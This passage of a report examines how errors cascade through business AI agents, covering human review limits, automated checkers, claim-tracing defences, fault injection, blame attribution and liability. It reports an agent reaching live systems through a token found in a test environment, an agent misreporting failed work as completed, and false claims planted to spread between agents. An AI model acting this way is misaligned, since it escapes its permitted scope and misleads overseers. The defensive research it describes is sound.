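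Cyera found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. It attributes the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. But without the number of agents in use, the figures can't show whether each agent became more likely to cause damage. Cyera also has a commercial reason to present the risk as large and growing. The collection is good evidence that agents have caused many kinds of damage, but it can't show how often cascades occur.

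Public databases also have limits. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to summarise news coverage. One entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), combines data breaches and attacks on company software under one heading. Counting such entries would measure news coverage more than separate failures, and the heading doesn't show whether any agents passed errors to each other.

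Cascades may also be hard to find because they appear under another name. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes cascading failures in its definition of multi-agent risks. One expert described interactions between agents as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk themselves. A database organized on that view might record a cascade as a deleted file or a wrong payment. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't provide a count either.

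There appears to be no well-documented public case in which one business agent's error spread through other agents and corrupted several companies' or departments' records. The closest examples are the false contact list in AI Village and the invisible failures at Eon. The contact list spread among agents in an experiment, not a business. The failures at Eon were a production fault between agents, but Eon reported no corrupted records.

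This lack of cases is weak evidence that cascades are rare when companies connect agents. Few companies had done so by mid-2026, and those that had may not have published their mistakes. A cascade may also look like a clerical error if staff see only a wrong invoice.

To estimate the rate of cascades, a company would have to check a known number of handoffs. If it checked 10,000 and found no cascade, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 10,000, as long as the handoffs were independent and the check would have caught any cascade. The result would apply only to similar work, and it could miss a rare outage that affects every agent at once.

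## How damage is limited and repaired

Few companies know how often their agents' errors spread, so they struggle to calculate how much protection is worth buying. They can still decide what should happen when an agent misreads an order. Measures range from the cheapest, which act before anything changes in a database, to the most expensive, which repair records that other agents and customers have already relied on.

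### Before an action

The surest way to avoid an agent's mistakes is not to use an agent. Reid and colleagues advise companies to ask first whether a fixed workflow could do the job, with a language model handling single steps and ordinary code deciding what comes next. The pre-written saga for the distributor's routine orders works this way. The model might still misread an email, but it couldn't skip the credit check or issue a made-up refund. However, a workflow handles only the cases that somebody foresaw, so a clerk has to take over if, for example, a customer wants the delivery split between two sites.

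Code can also check units, prices and totals against the system of record before a change goes through. A range check can flag an order that is suspicious even though its total is correct, such as one for 40 units from a customer who has always bought whole cases.

A person should approve steps that nobody can undo, such as sending out a lorry or deleting a database. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and refer irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones to a person.

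Approval helps only if the person can see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents that work with files and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The distributor's staff should therefore see "Pay $240 to a bank account that changed two days ago" rather than the name of a function.

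### How much people can review

Suppose the distributor grows to 20 agents, each proposing 30 actions an hour. If a careful review takes two minutes, the 600 actions need 1,200 minutes of review every hour, which is full-time work for 20 people, one for each agent. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, or 30 actions an hour, is full-time work for one person.

A reviewer who receives an hour's work every hour has no time for interruptions such as phone calls, so a queue soon forms. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

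The other 570 actions go ahead without human review. If 1% of all actions are wrong, the agents make six errors an hour. If the ranking puts half of those errors in the top 5%, the other three still go through, or 24 in an eight-hour day, even if the reviewer catches every error in the top 5%. The ranking may also be wrong in a consistent way. If it is based on dollar amount, the mistaken $800 invoice for order 7731 ranks as less risky than the correct one for $9,600.

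The distributor could use three of the 30 hourly reviews, or 120 in a 40-hour week, to check actions picked at random from those that would otherwise go unreviewed. If the reviewer found no errors in those 120, the distributor could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.5%, which still allows up to 14 unnoticed errors an hour. At this rate, random checks can find a common fault but take months to rule out a rare one.

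People who are asked to approve an agent's actions also stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it disguised a dangerous command as a routine prompt partway through a coding session. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker caught 89%. The comparison may favor the checker, because Anthropic was making it the default and paid testers may care less than people guarding their own data. But even if real employees did three times as well as the testers, they would miss most such commands.

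More reviewing can therefore make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only what would happen if people tired this way. Anthropic's results suggest that reviewers do get worse as prompts accumulate.

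To test a company's reviewers, Reid and colleagues suggest adding known bad actions, or replays of past near misses, to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the distributor adds 40 in a month and its reviewer catches 30, or 75%. If the ranking sends the reviewer only half of all errors, the ranking and reviewer together catch about 38% of all errors.

The software has to discard a faulty action planted to test reviewers, even if a reviewer approves it. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving people plenty of time to judge past cases, then comparing their results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. A large gap points to overwork, while a small gap with many misses suggests that the reviewers lack information or training. Planted actions test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

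### While the agents are working

A spending or rate limit can contain damage without any check on whether each action is correct. If the billing agent may pay at most 20 refunds an hour, a fault that keeps repeating a $240 refund can cost no more than $4,800 an hour. Reid and colleagues also recommend platform-wide limits on calls and resources. Without these, six agents could each stay within their own limit and still overload the billing system together. A limit won't stop an agent from getting one invoice wrong each day, and a limit based on a quiet month may block legitimate work in a busy one.

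Separate work areas, often called sandboxes, keep an agent's changes away from live records. The distributor could let an agent change 2,000 prices in a copy of the database, then have a program compare the copy with the original before applying the changes. A sandbox also needs its own narrowly scoped credentials. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but a token it found there also gave access to the live one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

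A circuit breaker stops calls to a system that keeps failing. After, say, five failed calls in a row to the haulage firm, the breaker "opens" and immediately rejects further calls. A minute later, it lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal work resumes; otherwise, it waits another minute and tests again. This keeps retries from overloading a failing system and gives the agent a clear failure to report.

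Retrying may often be pointless. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) analysed 57,240 public discussion threads from projects that build MCP servers in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Of the faults they could classify by type and duration, 91% lasted until somebody fixed them. The researchers note that these threads over-represent lasting faults because people mostly report what they can reproduce, so the share in daily operation is probably lower.

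Agents that keep attempting a forbidden action need a similar cut-off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that if the agent keeps trying actions the checker blocks, the tool eventually asks the user. But an ordinary circuit breaker counts only visible failures. The stock agent that reserved 40 units reported COMPLETED, so it would never have tripped one. The distributor should also count failed checks, and might pause the sales agent after three mismatched totals in an hour.

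### Tracing claims from message to message

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* acts on messages before the next agent reads them. Xie and colleagues placed a layer of software between the agents, which works as follows:

1. **Split the message.** A language model, GPT-4o-mini, breaks it into single claims. "Order 7731 is for 40 units and a lorry is free on Tuesday" becomes two.
2. **Record where each claim came from.** The layer keeps a "lineage graph" of claims, with the source and time of each and links to claims that support or contradict it. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones.
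3. **Compare.** A small model compares each new claim with the confirmed ones. It marks the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
4. **Check the yellow claims.** The lightest setting skips this step and forwards them with a warning. The middle setting checks those from influential agents, such as one that summarises for the others. The strictest checks them all, using outside evidence and a language model. True claims become confirmed and false ones turn red.
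5. **Intervene.** If a message contains a red claim, the layer holds the whole message back and returns it to the sender with the contradicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, the layer removes any claim that is still red and sends the rest.

The researchers planted one false claim in each run and tested the layer on the MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph frameworks. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages and with two existing defences: AGrail, which screens whole messages, and a control-flow guard that checks which agent may act next.

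| Defence | False claim kept out of the final result | Usable result without the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tracing, lightest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, strictest | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
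| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Xie and colleagues say the defence prevented final infection in "at least 89% of runs", but 89% is the average for the lightest setting, not a minimum. When the attacker presented the claim to the LangGraph agents as company policy, the lightest setting prevented infection in only 58% of runs. When the claim looked like an urgent security fix, all three settings prevented infection in 77% of LangGraph runs, so the extra checking made no difference.

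The averages also include plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without a defence. For disguised claims alone, the published results average 86% for the lightest setting and 6% for agents that reviewed their own messages, so the layer's advantage is larger than in the headline comparison with 32%.

A further test removed one part of the layer at a time. When the layer could detect errors but not block messages, it kept the false claim out in just 3% of runs, about the same as no defence (2%), and still used nearly 35,000 tokens.

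The distributor would have trouble reproducing these results. The researchers checked claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves, and no such source records whether a customer meant cases or units. Confirmed claims can also go out of date. If the graph holds "a case of P-118 contains 12 units" and the supplier reduces the case to 10, the layer will reject the correct new count. The layer reads only messages, so it misses a wrong stock level that reaches another agent through the database. It also takes one to two minutes longer per usable result than self-review, which is acceptable for an overnight report but slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

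### A second model as checker

Giving every agent a second model that approves its work could simplify efforts to limit damage. Anthropic's experience supports the idea, since its checker matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested and, unlike human reviewers, isn't affected by boredom.

The main objection to using a second model as a check is that two models often make the same mistake. The voting scheme of Patel and colleagues depends on errors being independent. It also runs each task 5 to 13 times, and they estimate that it increases delay by 47%. A second model also has trouble with the cases where a company most needs it. Turan had a model score the risk of 125 agent actions, chosen to be difficult. The model could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one as well, and a stronger model did only slightly better. Some of the apparent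 errors are debatable, because one person labelled the actions and three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about them.

Anthropic warns that its checker may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or the model has too little information about its surroundings. The "40" in order 7731 was ambiguous because it had no unit. A second model reading the same message would be no better able than the first to determine whether the customer wanted cases.

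Code should therefore check anything that code can settle, such as units, totals and limits. A second model is better suited to questions such as whether a reply to a complaint promises something the company doesn't offer. The distributor should test that model with the same planted errors it uses to test people.

### After an error

Suppose the warehouse discovers the mistake in order 7731 the next morning, after the sales agent has sold 300 units to someone else.

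The first step is quarantine. The distributor pauses the sales agent and marks the affected records so that neither people nor agents act on them. These records include any lesson the agent saved from the order. Quarantining the whole stock database would be safer but would stop all other sales.

Staff then search for affected records by tracing what the sales agent wrote to whatever depended on it, such as a payment reminder or the sale of 300 units. They also search by the type of error, listing every order whose reserved quantity differs from the number of cases ordered multiplied by the case size. This finds mistakes whichever agent made them. For errors that travelled in messages, Xie and colleagues' software can replay old logs to reconstruct how a false claim spread, even if it wasn't running at the time.

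Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the wrong reservation, but it would also erase every valid sale since then. Backups and checkpoints work best where one agent has been working alone, or where the damage is bad enough to justify re-entering a day's work. Otherwise the distributor has to make new entries that offset the wrong ones. It can easily replace the invoice, but the two orders need 780 units and the warehouse had 500, so somebody has to decide which customer waits for the missing 280.

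In REPA's recovery experiment, restoring one well-chosen agent brought back nearly all the lost accuracy. Repairing an agent doesn't correct the errors it has already caused, however, so any wrong invoices that resulted from a faulty sales agent must be corrected separately.

The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing each system's records with the others' and with what actually happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured its value by interrupting agents' actions with crashes and repeated requests. The full version of Xu's software recorded each action before starting it, attached a request key and, after a crash, checked the target system to see whether the change had happened. It produced no duplicates in 200 trials, while three simpler versions produced 117 each.

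Xu then turned off only the reconciliation. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after a change, the software couldn't determine whether the change had gone through. A request key can stop the distributor from charging a customer twice, but someone still has to find out whether the first charge succeeded. With reconciliation on, the software resolved all 100 cases, and in a dedicated recovery test it took a median of about a second or less. The full version's protection slowed it to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. The tests used 24 constructed cases and a small database on one machine, so the percentages won't apply to a real billing system.

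### What it costs to stop

Stopping the agents also causes damage. If the distributor halts everything at 10:00, some orders will have stock but no invoice, and others an invoice but no lorry. Similarly, Xu's software marked an action as complete only after saving evidence of the result. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, although the software had already sent the changes to the target system. Each step therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for whether to finish it, reverse it or hold it for a person.

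False alarms are a more constant problem. Suppose an automatic check catches 90% of the six wrong actions an hour and wrongly stops 2% of the 594 correct ones. Each hour it stops about five wrong actions and twelve correct ones, so roughly two thirds of its alarms are false. A reviewer needs 35 minutes of every hour to clear all 17. A reviewer who learns that alarms are usually false may also give less attention to the real ones.

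A defence can look effective simply because it stops so much activity. In Xie and colleagues' test, AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the false claim out of about three quarters of the runs, but fewer than one run in six produced a usable result. A company should count correctly completed orders as well as blocked errors.

### Testing the whole system with deliberate faults

These measures may each work alone but fail in combination, so a company needs to test them together. In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose and watch how the rest of the system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use in live services to Netflix's "Simian Army". *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that adds faults to model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and labels each one in the record so testers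 can tell it from a real fault.

The distributor could run these tests on a copy of its four databases:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reply | Hold back the stock agent's confirmation for ten minutes | One reservation, and no invoice until the confirmation arrives |
| Contradictory data | Set the case size to 12 in sales and 10 in the product record | The order stops and a person gets a question |
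| False result | Return a booking number that the haulage firm doesn't have | The sales agent doesn't promise a delivery date |
| Unavailable agent | Switch off billing after the stock agent has reserved the goods | The order waits, or the reservation expires |

After each test, a program compares all four databases with what they should contain.

Iannillo and colleagues ran 1,350 trials with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They injected errors, delays, wrong values and missing replies in the proportions they had found in the public threads. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished at least 88% of runs in every combination, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes. The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. Some of the loss was unavoidable,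 since an agent can't finish a task if the tool it needs never works. Results from two models in one family are also weak evidence about the best current models.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs testing the effects of faults in messages between agents. The researchers deliberately dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages on tasks such as running an online shop and fixing software. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80% failed. That share is partly due to strict marking, because some tasks were counted as failures when the answer was right but the supporting evidence was missing.

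Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. For messages that arrived with part of their content missing, the share was 76.2%. These failures are harder to notice because a message without its unit of measure, for example, still looks complete, while a lost message tends to cause a timeout.

Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs. Adding a second path that carried the worker agent's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision rescued 19–27%. This path helped only when the fault occurred after the evidence existed.

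Zhou and colleagues tried two repairs on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates fixed 68% of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again from the source fixed only the other 32%. A company that only retries failed calls would therefore not have fixed any failure caused by incomplete or altered content.

In one test, fetching the evidence again rescued all 18 runs when only the first message was corrupt, but none of 18 when the same fault also affected the replacement. For the distributor, a check on the case size is useful only if it reads the product record directly, because asking the sales agent to repeat its message would return the same bare "40".

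## How a failure is traced and who answers for it

After replacing the $800 invoice for order 7731 with one for $9,600, the distributor still needs to know what went wrong so it can determine which agent to repair and, if another company's agent took part, who pays. Whether anyone can find the cause depends largely on what the four systems recorded at the time.

### What to record

A useful log entry for the invoice might look like this:

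| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | T-5520, the same in all four systems |
| Step | 5, prompted by step 4 |
| Agent | Billing agent, version 3.2, copy 2 |
| Principal | The distributor, with the accounts manager as the agent's owner |
| Input | "Please invoice 40 of P-118 for order 7731" |
| Data version | Price list 12, with P-118 at $20 a unit |
| Permission | Issue invoices of up to $20,000 |
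| Action | Create invoice 90412 for 40 × $20 = $800 |
| Result | Invoice created and sent |

If only the action and result were recorded, the billing agent would look like the source of the error. The input shows that it received a number without a unit. The data version matters because the price list may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Reid and colleagues also recommend identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, since several may be running at once.

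In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much inputs help in tracing failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language-model agent search the records for the agent and step responsible. With complete records and the correct answer to each task, the language-model agent named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs, those figures fell to 56% and 19%.

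Logs that record complete inputs contain customers' details and sometimes passwords, which makes them worth stealing, as the support cases in the Drift theft were. The distributor should restrict access to the logs and delete them when they are no longer needed.

### The invoice with and without a shared identifier

A search for task T-5520 would return these entries from the four systems:

| Step | System | Input | Action |
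|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales | The customer's email | Record 40 cases of 12 units, at $20 a unit |
| 2 | Sales | Order 7731, version 1 | Ask the stock agent for "40 of P-118" |
| 3 | Stock | "40 of P-118" | Reserve 40 units |
| 4 | Sales | The stock agent's confirmation | Ask the billing agent to invoice "40 of P-118" |
| 5 | Billing | "40 of P-118" and price list 12 | Issue an invoice for $800 |
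| 6 | Shipping | "40 of P-118" | Book transport for 40 cases |

An investigator can start at step 5 and work backwards. The billing agent multiplied correctly, but the number it received from the sales agent at step 4 had no unit. The sales agent's record at step 1 included the unit, so the sales agent must have dropped it when writing its messages. The same search reveals the wrong reservation, which someone looking only at the invoice would miss.

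Now suppose each system logs only its own actions, under its own numbers. Sales has order 7731 for customer C-2041 at 7 p.m. on 30 November, Chicago time. Billing has invoice 90412 for customer 88310 at 1 a.m. on 1 December, in Coordinated Universal Time. Stock has a reservation that lists no customer, and shipping has 40 cases going to an address. The investigator has to know that the two customer numbers belong to the same company and that the two times are the same moment. Searching billing for $9,600 finds nothing, because the error changed the amount.

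If another customer ordered 40 single units of P-118 in the same minute, the stock log would contain two identical reservations. The investigator could guess which one belonged to order 7731 but couldn't confirm it from the logs.

A2A's task identifiers don't solve this, because each remote agent creates its own. The distributor should create one identifier, put it in the structured data of every message, and have a program reject any handoff without it.

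### The first error, the missed check and the harmful action

Even a complete log leaves room for argument about which step to blame. Three kinds of step contributed to the wrong invoice, and each calls for a different response:

| Kind of step | In order 7731 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The sales agent leaves out the unit | Change how the sales agent writes its messages |
| Missed check | The stock and billing agents accept a bare "40" | Reject requests without a unit |
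| Harmful action | The billing agent issues the $800 invoice | Replace the invoice |

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offer a rule for choosing one. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τₜ be the same run with step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. Step *t* is a decisive error if:

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τₜ) = 0

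If several steps qualify, the rule picks the earliest. For order 7731, that is step 2, the sales agent's first message without a unit.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule. They blame the step at which a later agent fails to catch an error, provided that catching it is that agent's job and the task can still recover. If the distributor had told the stock agent to compare every request with the order, Chen and colleagues would blame step 3. The two rules give different answers for the same log, so a company should choose one before a failure happens.

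The most conspicuous step in a failed run is often not the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the later steps trying to recover. A method that judges each step separately tends to pick one of those failed recovery attempts as the cause instead of the click.

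Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. Only 66 included an agent action that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible. Across other agents and tasks, the share of failed runs with such a step ranged from 0% to 87%. Likewise, if nobody invoices an order, the logs contain no harmful action.

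Reid and colleagues describe another such case, "diffuse causation", in which many reasonable actions interact to cause harm. The two agents that kept adding and removing a server are an example. Better logs would show the loop, but only the agents together, or whoever gave them incompatible goals, can be held responsible.

Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately marked the faulty steps in 289 logs, and their views differed in up to about 60% of cases. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. The paper ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so engineers can decide which to investigate first without assuming that only one step was at fault.

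### How well software finds the culprit

Zhang and colleagues, whose rule picks the earliest decisive error, also created Who&When, the best-known test of automatic methods for assigning blame. It contains logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer research questions. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

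The researchers then had GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best average scores for finding the agent and the step came from different methods, although people often quote them together. Reading everything at once scored 53.5% for the agent, and reading one step at a time scored 14.2% for the step.

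Methods published in 2026 do much better:

- EMFA, from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, works backwards from the visible failure through the steps that supplied its information. It separates the original error from steps that merely passed it on, picks up to four candidates, and asks a model whether correcting each would have saved the task.
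- DuoTrace, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, learns what successful runs look like. It keeps the most unusual 20% of steps, along with their immediate neighbours, and passes them to another method for a decision.
- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, include a simpler test, in which they just asked recent models.

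| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in 2025, best of the three ways of reading, without the correct answer | 51% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| EMFA | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| DuoTrace with an existing method, CORRECT | 72% | 59% | 72% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |

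Across all 184 cases, DuoTrace with CORRECT found the agent at fault 72.3% of the time and the step 50.0% of the time. The Claude percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long logs, about half the set. If so, one long log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points, and the two Claude models differ by a single log in the last column.

These scores need a baseline because mistakes tend to occur at predictable steps. In some of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67–96% of the time. In Who&When, where mistakes are less predictable, always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short logs, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the long ones. The best 2026 methods therefore do find evidence in the logs.

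The tracing software still picks the wrong step in most long logs, and those are probably closer to the log of an order that has passed through several departments. The test also covers research questions, not invoices, and every case has one labelled culprit. The distributor could use such software to decide where an engineer looks first, but shouldn't use it to decide who pays for the error.

The results are more useful when combined across many failures. Even in 2025, all three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent was most often at fault. A company with a hundred failed orders could find its least reliable agent this way without knowing exactly what happened in each one.

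### When the agents belong to different organisations

So far, one company has owned every log. Reid and colleagues' analysis of governance levels shows how much changes when it doesn't:

| Level | What the distributor can see | What it can stop | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: it governs every agent | All the logs | Any agent | Any change |
| Federated: several firms under agreed rules | Its own logs and whatever the rules make others share | Its own agents, though a shared platform may suspend others | Whatever the agreement provides |
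| Open: no common authority | Its own side of the exchange | Its own agents and its dealings with others | Very little, apart from legal action |

Suppose an outside haulage firm now runs the shipping agent. The distributor sends it a message with a field named `deadline`, meaning the day the goods must arrive. The haulier's agent reads this as the day to collect them, so the goods arrive a day late. Each firm's log shows its own agent following its own definition. The distributor can't cancel the trip on its own, and the haulier can't check what the sales agent told the customer.

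Reid and colleagues recommend a shared way to identify agents and their owners, and a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each firm signs the entries for its own agents. Signing commits the firm to one account, so the haulier couldn't later produce a different version, but it doesn't prove that an action happened.

The contract between the two firms should settle at least four matters before anything goes wrong:

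| Matter | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Logs | The shared task identifier, the fields to record, how long to keep them, and who may demand them |
| Notice | Whom to tell about an error, and how quickly |
| Correction | Who may cancel or change a booking, and until when |
| Loss | Who pays if one firm caused the error, if both did, or if nobody can tell |

Notifying the other firm is urgent because its agents will keep using the wrong information until they receive a correction. To allow time for corrections, Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. They also suggest that both agents restate the terms in fixed fields before committing. If collection and delivery had separate fields, this would expose the two meanings of "deadline".

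They advise deciding in advance whose interpretation will prevail in a dispute over losses. Otherwise each firm can insist that its agent acted correctly, leaving the customer waiting. If a late delivery costs $600, the contract might charge that amount to whichever firm skipped an agreed check, and split it equally if neither did.

A distributor dealing with an unknown purchasing agent in an open environment has no such contract to rely on. Its best protection is to verify the buyer and take payment before it dispatches anything.

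### What official guidance advises

The main guidance on agents is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, issued guidance on agentic AI with partner agencies in 2026. It advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also from 2026, covers responsibility in more detail. It recommends that companies limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, and divide duties clearly among everyone involved, including outside suppliers.

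The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit group that works on software security, lists defences against dangers such as cascading failures, insecure communication between agents and misuse of identity. It doesn't determine who is liable when these cause losses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and began work in 2026 on standards for agents' identity and authorisation.

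For the distributor, Singapore's framework is the most useful of these for dividing responsibility, and OWASP's list is the most useful for planning tests. Neither specifies log fields precisely enough for two companies to trace an order together. A company can make such advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires companies to log the full chain of actions, but only if they seek the certificate.

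### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess individuals' credit. These systems must record events automatically. Companies that use them must assign people to oversee them and must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them, so a company has to check which date applies to its system. An agent that reserves stock or invoices other businesses would normally fall outside the high-risk class.

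Other EU law covers more ordinary agents. If an agent exposes personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation usually requires the company responsible to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim for certain harms without proving negligence, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence. But it compensates only individuals, so the distributor couldn't use it to recover $8,800 from a software supplier. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most losses between companies to contracts and national law.

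Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two companies' programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So a company can't escape a bad deal merely by showing that no employee saw it, though ordinary rules on mistakes may help.

The Act also gives legal weight to agreed checks. Suppose a customer and the distributor agree that both will compare cases with units before accepting an order. The distributor runs the check, but the customer skips it. If an error occurs in transmission that the customer's check would have caught, the distributor may be able to avoid its effect. It is less clear whether this covers an agent that misreads a message that arrived intact.

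Courts also seem unlikely to let a company blame the agent itself. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. That decision doesn't bind courts in the United States or the EU, but its reasoning is simple enough for them to adopt.

### Naming someone in advance

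Because software and experts often can't identify the decisive step in a failure, Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability beforehand, to the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions. Someone can then start repairs without making the customer wait for an investigation. This approach also covers failures with no single cause. An agent can't fill this role, since it can't pay compensation and dismissal means nothing to it.

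The objection is that responsibility may fall on someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. The distributor might hold its accounts manager responsible for every wrong invoice, although the mistake in order 7731 began with another department's sales agent. A small haulier might accept a clause making it pay for all late deliveries because it needs the business, even though it can't see the distributor's logs. The distributor would then have little reason to fix its own agent.

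This is a good objection to careless assignments, but not to deciding in advance. The distributor can decide who fixes an error separately from who pays for it. The accounts manager corrects the customer's invoice immediately, and the sales department pays if the logs show the error began there. The manager also needs the power to pause the billing agent, read the sales agent's messages and require a field for the unit. The haulier needs equivalent terms in its contract, including at least access to the relevant logs and the right to refuse a booking with no clear delivery date.
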